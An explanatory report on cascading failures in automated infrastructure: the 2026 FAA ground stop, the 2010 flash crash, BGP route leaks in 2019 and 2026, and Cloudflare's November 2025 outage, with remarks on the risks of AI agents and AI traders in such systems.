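The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs US air traffic control over a dedicated telecommunications network, separate from the public internet. The network carries radar data and controllers' radio conversations with pilots. The defence contractor L3Harris has operated it since 2002 and is replacing its copper lines with fibre. In May 2026, L3Harris (2026) said it was adding 150 to 200 network paths a month with "zero operational disruptions".

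The trouble began with a new device at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. The device, which officials call a router, was meant to translate between the older and newer parts of the system, according to ABC News' *FAA leader to face Congress* (2026). Officials said technicians had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without problems.

That record was weaker evidence than it may seem. If each installation had a 2% chance of causing a flood, independently of the others, 68 in a row would still pass without one about a quarter of the time. Another of the new routers, installed a few weeks earlier at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, also malfunctioned.

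An L3Harris technician tried and failed to install the El Dorado router on 21 October. He tried again on 13 November, and the router began sending out connection attempts soon after he turned it on. The FAA measured about 1,000 attempts every four to five seconds. In an early account reported in CircleID's *FAA Nationwide Ground Stop Raises Concerns Over Aging Telecommunications Infrastructure*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said newer equipment kept working while older switches had problems.

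Radar and radio signals became unstable at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. The problem reached 17 of the 22 en-route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude. CircleID's early report said all 22, but the FAA's own account gives 17. Controllers at times had intermittent signals on both their primary and backup lines, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), so they could not always rely on the backup.

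The FAA halted departures at 3:54 p.m. and lifted the order at 8:19 p.m. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely, according to *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026).

Investigators traced the flood to El Dorado and Amarillo, and the network stabilized after L3Harris blocked traffic from both sites. This remedy was simpler than AT&T's because the flood still depended on its original sources. The FAA then switched off a broadcast function on about 60 similar routers and stopped installing new ones. Broadcasting sends the same message to many devices at once, which is efficient in normal operation but lets one faulty sender disrupt a large part of a network.

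### Competing explanations

In its explanation on 30 November, L3Harris said that two types of router were incompatible, that a recent change from copper to fibre had made the problem worse, and that this had "triggered a 'flooding' of messages". It asked the router's manufacturer for a software change as a permanent fix.

The next day, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford emphasised different details to Congress. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that he said the technician did not know about a fault in the main fibre line, which prevented him from configuring the router properly. The technician forced the change through anyway, which set off a cascade on a backup copper line.

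On 2 December Duffy blamed a configuration error that had produced "a loop of data", along with inadequate monitoring. He also admitted that the FAA should have supervised its contractor better, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). His department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring.

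The evidence is in dispute. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026) reports that Duffy told senators L3Harris would not hand over its logs. L3Harris denies withholding network test logs and says it will cooperate with the inspector general. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the device's manufacturer, Juniper, says the device worked as the installer had configured it. It also says the device was a "Circuit to Packet platform" rather than a router, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026).

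These explanations could all be partly right. A bad line could have led to a bad configuration, and an older router could have reacted badly to the result. But a faulty line in Arkansas does not explain why the Texas router malfunctioned too. A weakness common to these devices, or to how L3Harris configured them, would explain both. The FAA's decision to change about 60 others suggests it took this possibility seriously. Each party has an interest in who is blamed, so the cause remains unsettled until the inspector general reports.

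Monitoring was also a problem on the same network in 2009, when a technician from Harris, which later merged into L3Harris, installed a misconfigured router during planned maintenance. The resulting outage delayed 820 flights, according to Hanson (2026) in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. Staff detected a problem within eight minutes, but finding its source was much harder, according to eWeek's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure*. Alarms for overloaded processors had not alerted anyone, and other maintenance was taking place in Virginia.

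Duffy has said L3Harris was again too slow to locate the problem in 2026. AI might be good at locating such problems, and operators such as Deutsche Telekom already use agents to diagnose faults. A monitoring agent that only recommends which site to block could save hours without being able to change the network.

### How many flights

Published counts of cancelled flights range from about 12,000 to nearly 20,000. Hanson gives the FAA's figure of 12,462 and notes the agency's warning that the ground stop did not directly cause all of these cancellations. Scribner dates them to the Friday of the outage. On 1 December, The Straits Times reported that more than 18,000 flights had been "disrupted" and mentioned three days of delays and cancellations. The next day it described the flights as cancelled. Richardson (2026), in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*,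 gives "nearly 20,000" cancellations.

The longer period probably explains most of the difference. The FAA's figure is the safest for the day itself, while 18,000 is a reasonable estimate of the wider disruption, not of cancellations alone.

### Identical and mismatched equipment

A filter that inspected each message separately would have had trouble stopping either storm. AT&T's switches were sending ordinary messages about calls, and the FAA's new routers were trying to connect. The damage came from the timing of the messages at AT&T and from their number at the FAA. Limiting how many connection attempts one device could send might have contained the 2026 flood, since only two sites were producing it. A similar limit would have helped AT&T less, because two messages close together were enough to reset a switch.

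Both storms also began during the kind of routine work that operators want to automate. AT&T's recovery software reset a switch to clear a fault, and L3Harris was replacing old equipment. An AI agent doing the same work could set off the same reactions, even if every command it issued was valid. It would also need to recognize when to stop. According to Bedford, the technician in El Dorado went ahead even though the router would not configure properly.

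The two cases support different conclusions about whether networks should use more varied equipment. AT&T's failure spread because all 114 switches had the same defect, and switches with different software might have stopped it. But if L3Harris is right, the FAA's flood of messages came from two types of router that could not work together. Adding a second type may protect a network from one defect while creating another that appears only when the two types interact, as with the radio controllers that work well alone but conflict when paired.

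Two complete networks from different suppliers, with as little traffic between them as possible, would have fewer chances to clash than two types of router on the same network. They would also cost more, and the FAA could not avoid mixing old and new equipment while it replaced its lines site by site. The ground stop is only tentative evidence against variety in equipment. If the inspector general finds that a configuration error alone produced the loop, the mismatch may have mattered little.

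## The stock market flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The fall in this "flash crash" erased $1 trillion in market value in minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). Trading programs spread the fall by reacting to prices and volumes that other programs had just changed. The program at the centre of the official account followed a fixed rule and used no AI. The exchange where the crash began had logged every trade, so investigators had much better records than those in the ground stop inquiry, which has run into a dispute over logs.

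### How one large sale reached the whole market

Two US regulators investigated the crash: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the regulators' joint report of September 2010 and adds its own analysis of the trades.

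The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. One contract was worth $50 for each point of the index, or a little over $50,000 at the time. Markets had been nervous all day, largely because of bad economic news from Europe, as the CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) noted in *Crash Cart*. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against losses on its shares. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or speed.

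Other traders, including high-frequency traders and arbitrageurs, absorbed the selling at first. High-frequency traders use programs that trade very rapidly and avoid holding many contracts for long. Arbitrageurs profit from price differences between markets. As E-minis became cheap, arbitrageurs bought them and sold the matching shares and funds, which spread the selling to the stock market.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Over the same 13 minutes, long-term sellers sold a net 80,000 contracts and long-term buyers bought only about 50,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fast traders could not fill that gap. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. They resold contracts, often to one another, which added to the volume without bringing in lasting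 buyers.

At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Individual shares kept falling. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price drops to a chosen level. Few buyers were left, so these orders pushed prices down further. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. By 3:08 the E-mini had almost returned to its starting price, and most shares had recovered too.

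### When volume looks like demand

Selling a fixed share of recent volume is normally sensible, because heavy trading usually means many people are willing to buy. But volume includes every trade, even those between programs designed to resell within seconds. Kyle argued in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (2014) that this "hot potato" trading, combined with the 9% rule, sped up the selling.

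A simplified example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose other investors trade 20,000 contracts a minute among themselves, and buyers who plan to keep their contracts would take up to 2,000 a minute from the program. Each contract the program sells changes hands eight times within the minute, mostly between fast traders. The program starts by selling 9% of 20,000, or 1,800 contracts.

| Minute | Program sells | Total volume | Contracts still without a lasting buyer |
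|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 34,400 | 0 |
| 2 | 3,096 | 44,768 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 4,029 | 52,233 | 3,125 |
| 4 | 4,701 | 57,608 | 5,826 |

Lasting demand stays the same, but the program's sales more than double in three minutes because it counts the fast traders' activity as demand. By the fourth minute, the fast traders and slower market makers would have to hold about 5,800 contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that in the real market the two groups together never held more than 6,000.

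If *S* is the number of contracts the program sells in one minute and *m* is the number of times each changes hands, the next minute's sales are

*S*′ = 0.09 × (20,000 + *mS*).

With *m* = 1, sales level off at 1,978 a minute, and the lasting buyers can take them all. With *m* = 8, sales level off at about 6,400 a minute, more than three times what those buyers want. If *m* is 12 or more, 0.09*m* is above 1, so sales grow until something outside the formula stops them. AT&T's resets multiplied in much the same way when each caused more than one other.

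The example leaves out price. In a real market, a lower price attracts some buyers and frightens other traders into selling, so the loop could be weaker or stronger than in the example. The size of the effect in 2010 is uncertain because Kirilenko and colleagues' data don't show how many times each of the program's contracts changed hands.

### How the trading pause worked

The exchange had designed its pause for chains of stop-loss orders, in which each order pushes the price down far enough to set off the next. Before letting a chain run, the exchange's software checked whether the chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent. If so, the software stopped all trades for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market then reopened with an auction like the one that opened each trading day.

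The E-mini reopened slightly higher after the five-second pause and gained more than 40 points in the next three minutes, according to a speech published by CME Group, which runs the exchange. The timing suggests that the pause helped, and five seconds is a long time for programs that trade in milliseconds. Prices might have turned without the pause, though, since they had already fallen far enough to attract bargain hunters.

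The pause did not stop the selling program, which ran until 2:51, FOW reports. By the regulators' figures, the program sold about 40,000 contracts in those last few minutes, roughly 7,000 a minute, compared with about 2,700 a minute during the fall. The market absorbed much faster selling once buyers had returned.

### Disputes over the cause

CME Group (2010) objected to the attention on the selling program, noting that more than half of the sale took place while prices were rising and that the program made up less than 5% of all selling in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. The company also argued that the program adapted to the market because it sold more only when others traded more, which is the same 9% rule that the regulators faulted for ignoring price. As the exchange's owner, CME Group had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly, but the regulators'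 figures support its claim about the timing of the sale.

The 5% figure is less decisive, because the program based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so its sales lagged whenever volume jumped. In the example above, the program accounts for only 5.2% of the first minute's volume. But volume would have had to grow by about 80% every minute to keep the program's share below 5% for three and a half minutes, so the delay probably explains only part of the low share. The type of order may explain more. Kirilenko and colleagues cite research that found half of the program's orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price and may go unfilled in a falling market.

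Chilton said "there was no one culprit" for the crash. The sale was large enough to strain the market, but other sellers and the lack of buyers also contributed.

Five years later, London police arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted to spoofing, which means placing orders you intend to cancel. One of his programs typically placed five large sell orders a little above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, usually within half a second, so that nobody would accept them. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and lowered their prices. On the day of the crash he switched this program on about 14 times, and while it was active its orders made up more than 20% of all visible sell orders.

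Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. Neither charge required the government to prove that he had caused the crash, and the spoofing count concerned orders he placed in 2014. In January 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after he had spent four months in jail. Bloomberg News' *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing* (2020) reported only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash, while the Los Angeles Times quoted authorities saying that his trades helped start it.

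A 2015 commentary from S&P Global understated Sarao's orders when it argued that, at $170 million to $200 million, they were too small to matter much next to the $4.1 billion sale. At that day's prices, they came to more than 3,000 contracts, about as many as the selling program sold in an average minute while prices fell. Other programs could also react to the orders even if they were never filled.

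Spoofing alone was probably not enough to cause the crash. Sarao used the same program more than 3,600 times over several years, including on the two days before the crash, without a similar collapse. He also logged off about a minute before the steepest fall, according to an account quoted in Slashdot's *Whatever Happened to the 'Flash Crash' Trader?*. His orders may have further weakened the market, but they probably did not set off the final plunge.

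Kirilenko and colleagues found evidence that the fast traders did not start the crash either. They identified the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little. These accounts made about 34% of all trades by volume on the previous three days and about 29% on the day of the crash. The researchers also found that, second by second, the accounts' holdings moved with the price in the same way during the fall as on the earlier days.

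That ordinary behaviour could still have made the fall worse. Unlike the slower market makers, the fast traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices dropped much further. Moments later, the remaining buy orders covered barely half that number. Kirilenko and colleagues make no claim about cause, because prices and holdings affect each other. The evidence for amplification therefore rests on this timing, but it suggests that a program can do harm without malfunctioning or changing its behaviour, as ARPANET's routing did.

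### AI traders that act alike

The flash crash involved programs with different jobs that set one another off. Financial regulators now also worry about AI systems making the same trade at the same time. *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, considers how this might happen. If many firms relied on a few models or data sets, they could end up holding similar positions and acting in similar ways, according to a summary by Finextra. If the shared model were wrong, the result would be a synchronized error. Even a correct model could cause trouble if it led all the firms to sell at once.

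Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, returned to this subject in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*. She said that agents which respond alike to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. The Bank is considering market-wide pauses and "kill switches" to halt trading by faulty AI. Euronext reports that Breeden also said it was unlikely to be realistic for a person to approve every action by an agent. Approving every action would be just as difficult for a telecom operator such as T-Mobile, which had 30,000 antenna adjustments in one storm.

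In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) told a parliamentary committee in April that financial firms did not yet appear to have adopted advanced AI in ways that posed a risk to the whole system. She expected the risk to grow, possibly fast, because firms intended to make more use of advanced AI. The Bank was working with foreign counterparts on simulations to find out when AI trading agents would herd, and whether changing the agents' goals would prevent it. Such simulations can show which conditions produce herding, but not how often real traders meet those conditions.

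International work is at a similar stage. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 countries, published a report in October 2025 on monitoring AI adoption and the weaknesses it might create. According to Breeden's letter, the board's priorities for 2026 include sound practices for financial firms that use AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some industry members at a June 2026 meeting advised against trying to forecast specific outcomes and preferred exercises that explore how things might fail.

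The 2010 crash supports part of this concern. It shows that fast programs, even fairly simple ones, can react to one another badly enough to empty a market of buyers. It is much weaker evidence about identical AI models, because the main participants followed different strategies.

### How far the comparison with telecom goes

Network software can make the same mistake as the selling program if it estimates demand by counting activity. Suppose 1,000 phones fail to connect and each tries five more times. A controller that counts attempts will register 6,000 requests and may move phones to neighbouring cells to relieve congestion, even though most of the requests are repeats. Counting different phones, or completed connections, would give a better estimate.

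The remedy, a five-second pause in trading, is harder to copy in a communications network. A trader who has to wait five seconds to sell usually loses little, but a network that carries emergency calls cannot turn away all traffic until its software is stable again. Exchanges can also cancel trades made at absurd prices, and they cancelled many after the crash. A network operator can restore a router's old settings but cannot reverse the effects of a call failing to reach an ambulance service.

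Even a short stop can make a network failure worse. When AT&T's switches reset in 1990, they stopped for about as long as E-mini trading did in 2010, and the backlog they then released helped spread the failure. The exchange also had a backlog, but traders could withdraw their orders before trading resumed, and the auction matched the remaining orders together. An overloaded network would need a similarly controlled restart, for example by admitting waiting calls a few at a time.

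A falling price eventually attracts buyers, who help the market recover, but a congested network line attracts no new capacity.

Unlike markets, operators can pause the controllers and leave the traffic running. Base stations and routers can keep working on their existing settings while the software that adjusts them stops making changes. This would break a cycle between an energy saver and a load balancer, but it would have done little for AT&T or the FAA, where the messages themselves caused the damage. Pausing could also preserve a bad setting. If the controllers stop just after the energy saver has switched off a cell, the cell stays off when the evening crowd arrives. The operator would therefore need to choose safe settings in advance and return to those.

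The pause would also have to cover the right controllers. In 2010, shares kept falling after trading in the E-mini paused, and CME Group urged regulators to require similar pauses and price limits in every market. Freezing only the radio controllers could leave those in the core and transport networks reacting to an unusual situation. But a single switch that froze every controller in a country would be another shared component, so one false alarm could leave the whole network unable to adjust.

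## The route optimizer that misdirected internet traffic in June 2019

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, whose routers direct traffic using routes they receive from one another. On 24 June 2019, a program at a small provider in Pennsylvania created routes meant only for the provider's own use. The routes leaked to other networks, and for about two hours routers around the world sent traffic for Cloudflare, Amazon and others into links far too small to carry it. The program was ordinary automation, not AI, and it had not malfunctioned.

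### How networks exchange directions

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which internet addresses they can reach. Each announcement specifies a block of addresses and lists the networks that traffic would cross to reach it. A network that accepts an announcement can add itself to the list and pass it on, so a new route can spread worldwide within minutes.

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, announces the address block 104.26.0.0/20. Each address has 32 bits, and "/20" means that the first 20 are the same throughout the block. The other 12 can vary, so the block holds 2¹², or 4,096, addresses, from 104.26.0.0 to 104.26.15.255. A /21 block is half that size.

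If two announced blocks contain the same address, routers follow the announcement for the smaller one, even if its path is longer. This lets a company announce one large block from its headquarters and a small part of it from a branch office. But it also means a network can attract someone else's traffic by announcing part of their block.

A network pays its providers to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet, and exchanges traffic with its peers as equals. By convention, it passes routes from providers and peers only to its own customers. A route leak occurs when routes spread beyond the networks that were meant to use them. In a common type, a customer passes one provider's routes to another provider and so offers to carry traffic between the two. BGP does not prevent this. *RFC 9234*, an internet standard on leak prevention, attributes most leaks to faulty or missing filters and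 poor coordination between networks.

### What happened on 24 June

BGP ignores how busy a line is, so one of a provider's lines may be full while another is nearly empty. DQE Communications, the Pennsylvania provider, balanced its lines with a route optimizer made by the software company Noction. The optimizer split other networks' address blocks into smaller ones so that DQE could send traffic for each part over a different line. One of the new routes was for 104.26.0.0/21, the lower half of Cloudflare's block. As intended, DQE's routers preferred this route because it was more specific.

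DQE also announced the new routes to a customer, the metals manufacturer Allegheny Technologies, whose own network announced a single block of 256 addresses. Allegheny, which was also a Verizon customer, passed the routes on to Verizon, which accepted them and announced them to other large networks. Routers that received both announcements for an address such as 104.26.0.1 chose the /21, which led through Verizon, Allegheny and DQE.

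Levy (2019) analyzed archived routing data in *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts…* and found that the leak lasted from 10:34:25 to 12:38:54 UTC. The route for 104.26.0.0/21 appeared 11 seconds after the leak began and remained for almost two hours. It led to Cloudflare through one of the large carriers that served DQE, but the smaller networks on the way could not handle the traffic. Henthorn-Iwane (2019), in *Cloudflare Users Burned by Internet Routing Pile-Up*, reported severe packet loss for users in the United States, Canada and Britain.

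Cloudflare lost about 15% of its global traffic at the worst point, according to its *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet Offline Today*. The Register's *BGP super-blunder* reports that the leak covered more than 20,000 address blocks, or roughly 2% of the internet. Levy cites a count of about 2,400 affected networks.

This was a synchronized error, because routers around the world applied their normal rule to the same misleading announcements. In ARPANET's oscillations, nodes reacted too strongly to congestion, but BGP routers did not react to it at all, so they kept sending traffic into the overloaded links. The leak ended only after Cloudflare's engineers reached DQE by phone and DQE stopped announcing the routes to Allegheny.

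### The vendor's reply and Verizon's part

Noction acknowledged that its product had created the routes but blamed the leak mainly on inadequate filters at all three networks. The company said it tests for leaks when a customer first lets the optimizer change live routes, but that people can make mistakes when they later add or change connections. An AI agent that balanced traffic across lines in the same way could pass every test inside its own network and still cause the same kind of leak if the filters at the network's edge were wrong.

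Critics said the optimizer should have marked its routes with NO_EXPORT, a standard tag that tells routers not to announce a route to other networks. Levy argued that the tag would have helped immensely. Noction replied that routers often lose it, that it does not suit companies running several networks, and that in some configurations it would stop customers from receiving legitimate routes.

The tag could not have replaced filters, but it would have provided a second barrier if they failed. About a year later, after another leak, Job Snijders wrote in *Issue with Noction IRP default setting* that, of the commercial off-the-shelf products of this kind he knew of, only Noction's did not set the tag by default. Noction has published instructions for filters that keep the optimizer's routes inside a customer's network.

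Cloudflare put most of the blame on Verizon, whose lack of filtering it attributed to "sloppiness or laziness". The incident had harmed Cloudflare, but its technical criticism is sound, since a metals company with one small block of addresses had no reason to announce thousands of others. Verizon told The Register only that some of its home internet customers had had an intermittent disruption, and did not explain why it had accepted the routes. Snijders, then at the carrier NTT, described a "cascading catastrophic failure both in process and technologies" in a message to NANOG (2019), a mailing list for network operators.

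### Checks that could have stopped the leak

The simplest check is a prefix limit, which closes a connection if a neighbour announces more address blocks than expected. Even a high limit would have stopped Allegheny's announcements. But a limit cannot detect a leak of only a few routes, and closing the connection also cuts off the neighbour's legitimate traffic.

Verizon could also have filtered the announcements against a routing registry, a public database where networks record the blocks and customers they expect to announce. Levy found a registry entry that listed DQE, Allegheny and 39 other networks, but not Cloudflare. A filter built from it would have rejected the leaked routes. Registry filters depend on accurate data, though, and MANRS, an industry initiative on routing security, warns that not all registries authenticate their entries.

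Three of the largest carriers, AT&T, NTT and Telia, avoided the leak with a different filter. The largest carriers all connect to one another directly, so none should offer another a route through a third. The paths Verizon announced in this leak ran through Level 3 or Cogent, which are also among the largest carriers, so AT&T, NTT and Telia rejected them. This filter misses leaked paths that do not include a second such carrier.

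Origin validation checks the network at the end of a route's path against a signed record. The holder of an address block publishes this record in the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), stating which network may announce the block and how small the announced parts may be. Cloudflare's record for 104.26.0.0/20 allowed nothing smaller than a /20, so any network that checked would have found the /21 invalid. AT&T did check routes from its peers, but Borkenhagen (2019) wrote in *AT&T/as7018 now drops invalid prefixes from peers* that the company still accepted invalid routes from customers. Verizon received the leaked routes from a customer, so checking only peer routes would not have stopped them there.

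Origin validation would not have removed the whole leak. Levy attributed all the leaked Cloudflare routes to the optimizer, but Henthorn-Iwane found that traffic for some blocks the optimizer had not split also moved to the path through Allegheny. Verizon probably chose that path because networks usually prefer routes from paying customers. The unsplit blocks had the right size and origin, so origin validation would have accepted them.

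Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) covers this gap by checking the path. Each network publishes a signed list of its providers. When Verizon receives a route from a customer, every earlier step in the path should also run from a customer to its provider. The step from DQE to Allegheny ran from a provider to its customer. If DQE had published its list, Allegheny would not have been on it, and Verizon could have rejected the route. APNIC (2026), the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, notes that networks further along the path can make the same check if the first network does not.

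ASPA has weaknesses too. Zhang and Herdes explain in *ASPA* that a provider can still send its own customers a forged path, because the records do not cover links between peers. Incomplete lists can also block legitimate traffic. Bruijnzeels (2026) describes in *ASPA* how two networks left a third off their lists because they regarded it as a peer, although it was acting as a provider for the newer IPv6 addresses. The omission caused a working path to fail the check at an industry meeting where the organizers' network checked ASPA records.

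### The leak of 22 January 2026

Cloudflare caused a leak of its own in January 2026 through an automated change to its routing policy. Herdes and Strickx explain in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (2026) that the company wanted its Miami router to stop announcing addresses for a data centre in Bogotá. They do not attribute the error to AI.

The router had rules about which routes it could announce to each group of neighbours. One rule allowed a route if it was internal and appeared on a list of Bogotá addresses. The automation deleted the list but left the rest of the rule, so the router accepted every internal IPv6 route for announcement, including routes that Cloudflare had learned from peers such as Meta. The change deleted one line from each of nine policies, and Herdes and Strickx note that it looked innocent at a glance.

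The leak began at 20:25 UTC, and staff started investigating 15 minutes later. At 20:50 they restored the old configuration by hand and paused the automation on that router so it could not repeat the change. In those 25 minutes, the extra traffic congested Cloudflare's lines between Miami and Atlanta. The router also discarded up to 12 gigabits per second of traffic meant for other networks, because its filters accepted only traffic for Cloudflare and its customers.

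Most of the 2019 defences would have been little help. Cloudflare announced Meta's routes to Lumen, the carrier that now includes Level 3, and Lumen passed them on. Meta was still the correct origin, so origin validation could not detect the leak. Routing data published by Herdes and Strickx shows that the routes also reached Arelion, the new name for Telia's carrier business. Arelion's filter had protected it in 2019, but this time the path beyond Lumen contained only Cloudflare and Meta, and neither is the kind of carrier the filter checks for.

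The following table compares the two leaks, assuming that the receiving network applied each check.

| Check | Split blocks, 2019 | Whole blocks, 2019 | Meta's routes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix limit | Stops them | Stops them | Depends on the limit set for Cloudflare |
| Registry filter | Stops them | Stops them | Stops them if the entries are accurate |
| Origin validation | Stops those with a signed record | Misses them | Misses them |
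| ASPA | Stops them if DQE has a record | Stops them if DQE has a record | Stops them if Meta has a record |

Cloudflare planned to test automatically for empty or faulty policy rules before deployment and to block the export of routes learned from peers and providers. It had reason to expect another leak, since Herdes and Strickx call this one very similar to one of the company's outages in 2020. Withdrawing correct routes can also cause an outage, as happened at Facebook in 2021. Cloudflare (2026) reports that another of its changes withdrew some customers' routes on 20 February 2026, but that the system applied the change gradually and staff reversed it before it reached every customer.

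### How widely networks use the checks

Prefix limits and registry filters are private router settings, so it is hard to tell how many networks use them. Records for origin validation are public and have spread quickly. IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) found that the share of announced blocks with a valid record rose from 54.0% in September 2025 to 70.3% a year later. China accounted for almost 60% of the growth, counted by addresses.

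Records help only if networks reject routes that conflict with them. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) cites measurements showing that 12.3% of networks are fully protected by origin validation and 36.2% do not validate at all. Yet IPinfo found that a typical invalid route was visible from only two of its observation points, compared with 596 for a valid one. Both findings can be true if the large networks in the middle of the internet filter routes for the smaller ones. Partial adoption can also hide an attack. IPinfo describes research on cases in which a network's neighbours reject a false route, so the network's own routing tables look normal, but older networks that do not validate still divert its traffic.

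BTW Media reports that 4,644 of the 4,651 extra routes in a 2025 leak at the US provider Cox would have failed origin validation. But attackers can get around this check by leaving the origin unchanged. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) describes attackers who first posed as the origin of Chinese carriers' address blocks, then switched to forging the path.

ASPA is at a much earlier stage. About 0.5% of networks had published a record around the time of the January leak, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). The number of networks with records had reached 4,136 by 16 November 2026, according to Zhang's *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them* (2026), but the standard was still a draft. Few routers could perform the check in June, and Bruijnzeels found that 93.7% of a sample of 700,000 paths to the largest carriers and similar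 networks were not covered by any other network's record.

Another safeguard lets networks mark a route as suitable only for customers, so that networks further along the path can recognize a leak. Cloudflare plans to adopt it, but its *BGP Role model* reports that two of the largest carriers remove the mark from routes they forward.

If the 2019 leak happened again, networks that validate origins would reject 104.26.0.0/21 and the other split blocks that have signed records. Stopping the leaked routes for whole blocks would depend on ASPA, and so on which carrier each path crossed. Cogent has published an ASPA record declaring that it has no providers, so a network in Verizon's position could reject a path from Cogent to DQE. Zhang found that Lumen had published no such record by mid-November 2026. Unless DQE had published its own record, the same check on a path through Lumen would return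 "unknown", and the network would normally accept the route.

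## One faulty file on every server: Cloudflare in November 2025

Websites use Cloudflare's servers to check incoming requests and pass on the legitimate ones. On 18 November 2025, most of this traffic failed for about three hours after Cloudflare's automation sent every server a file that crashed the software handling the requests. The file belonged to a machine-learning model, but the faults were in the ordinary software around the model. Like the 2019 route leak, this was a synchronized error.

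### How a permission change crashed the servers

One of Cloudflare's services detects bots, programs that visit websites automatically, for example to copy their content or try stolen passwords. A model scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, and customers use the scores to decide which requests to block. The model bases each score on individual traits of the request, called features. Every few minutes, Cloudflare automatically built a new file listing these features and sent it to its whole network.

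Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, explained the fault in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025). The program that built the file asked a database system for the columns of a particular table, without specifying which database held the table. This had been harmless because the program's account could see only one database. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began to let accounts see a second one, which held the underlying data, so that they could control each user's access more precisely. The same query now returned columns from both databases, so the file contained many duplicates.

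The traffic software set aside memory for at most 200 features. When a file exceeded that limit, the software had no instructions for handling the error, so it crashed and visitors saw an error page. The limit should have left plenty of room, since the model was using only about 60 features and doubling that gives about 120. Prince writes that the query's results "more than" doubled, but does not explain how the file got past 200.

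Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its traffic software at the time, and only the new version crashed. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots also blocked real people. Customers on the old version who did not use the scores saw no effect.

### Why the failure came and went

The database ran on a cluster of machines, and engineers were changing the permissions on a few machines at a time. Every five minutes, the query ran on one part of the cluster, and it produced a bad file only if that part had the new permissions. The network failed after each bad file and recovered after each good one, until the engineers had changed the whole cluster and every file was bad.

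A staged rollout applies a change to a small part of a system first and widens it only if nothing breaks. The engineers were changing the database gradually, but each file it produced still went to every server. If they had changed 10% of the cluster, about one file in ten would have been bad, and each bad file would have brought down the whole network for five minutes. Sending a bad file to only 10% of the servers would have caused the same average share of failed requests, but the other 90% would have kept working, and engineers could have compared them with the broken ones.

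The alternation also misled the staff, because an internal error does not usually fix itself and then return. They suspected an attack, partly because several very large ones had occurred recently. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to fail at the same time, and some staff took this as further evidence of an attack. The first visible symptom was in a storage service that other products relied on, so engineers began by limiting traffic there. An AI agent with the same evidence could have made the same mistake, and might have started blocking legitimate visitors within seconds.

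An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but staff were not confident until 13:37 that the bot file was the trigger. They stopped producing new files at 14:24. By 14:30 they had sent out an older file, and most traffic was flowing again.

Cloudflare's accounts differ on how long the main outage lasted. Prince gives the start as 11:20 in his text and 11:28 in his timeline. The monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025) saw failures from about 11:30, which supports the later time and a duration of about three hours. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan it published a month later, gives two hours and ten minutes, which fits neither start time.

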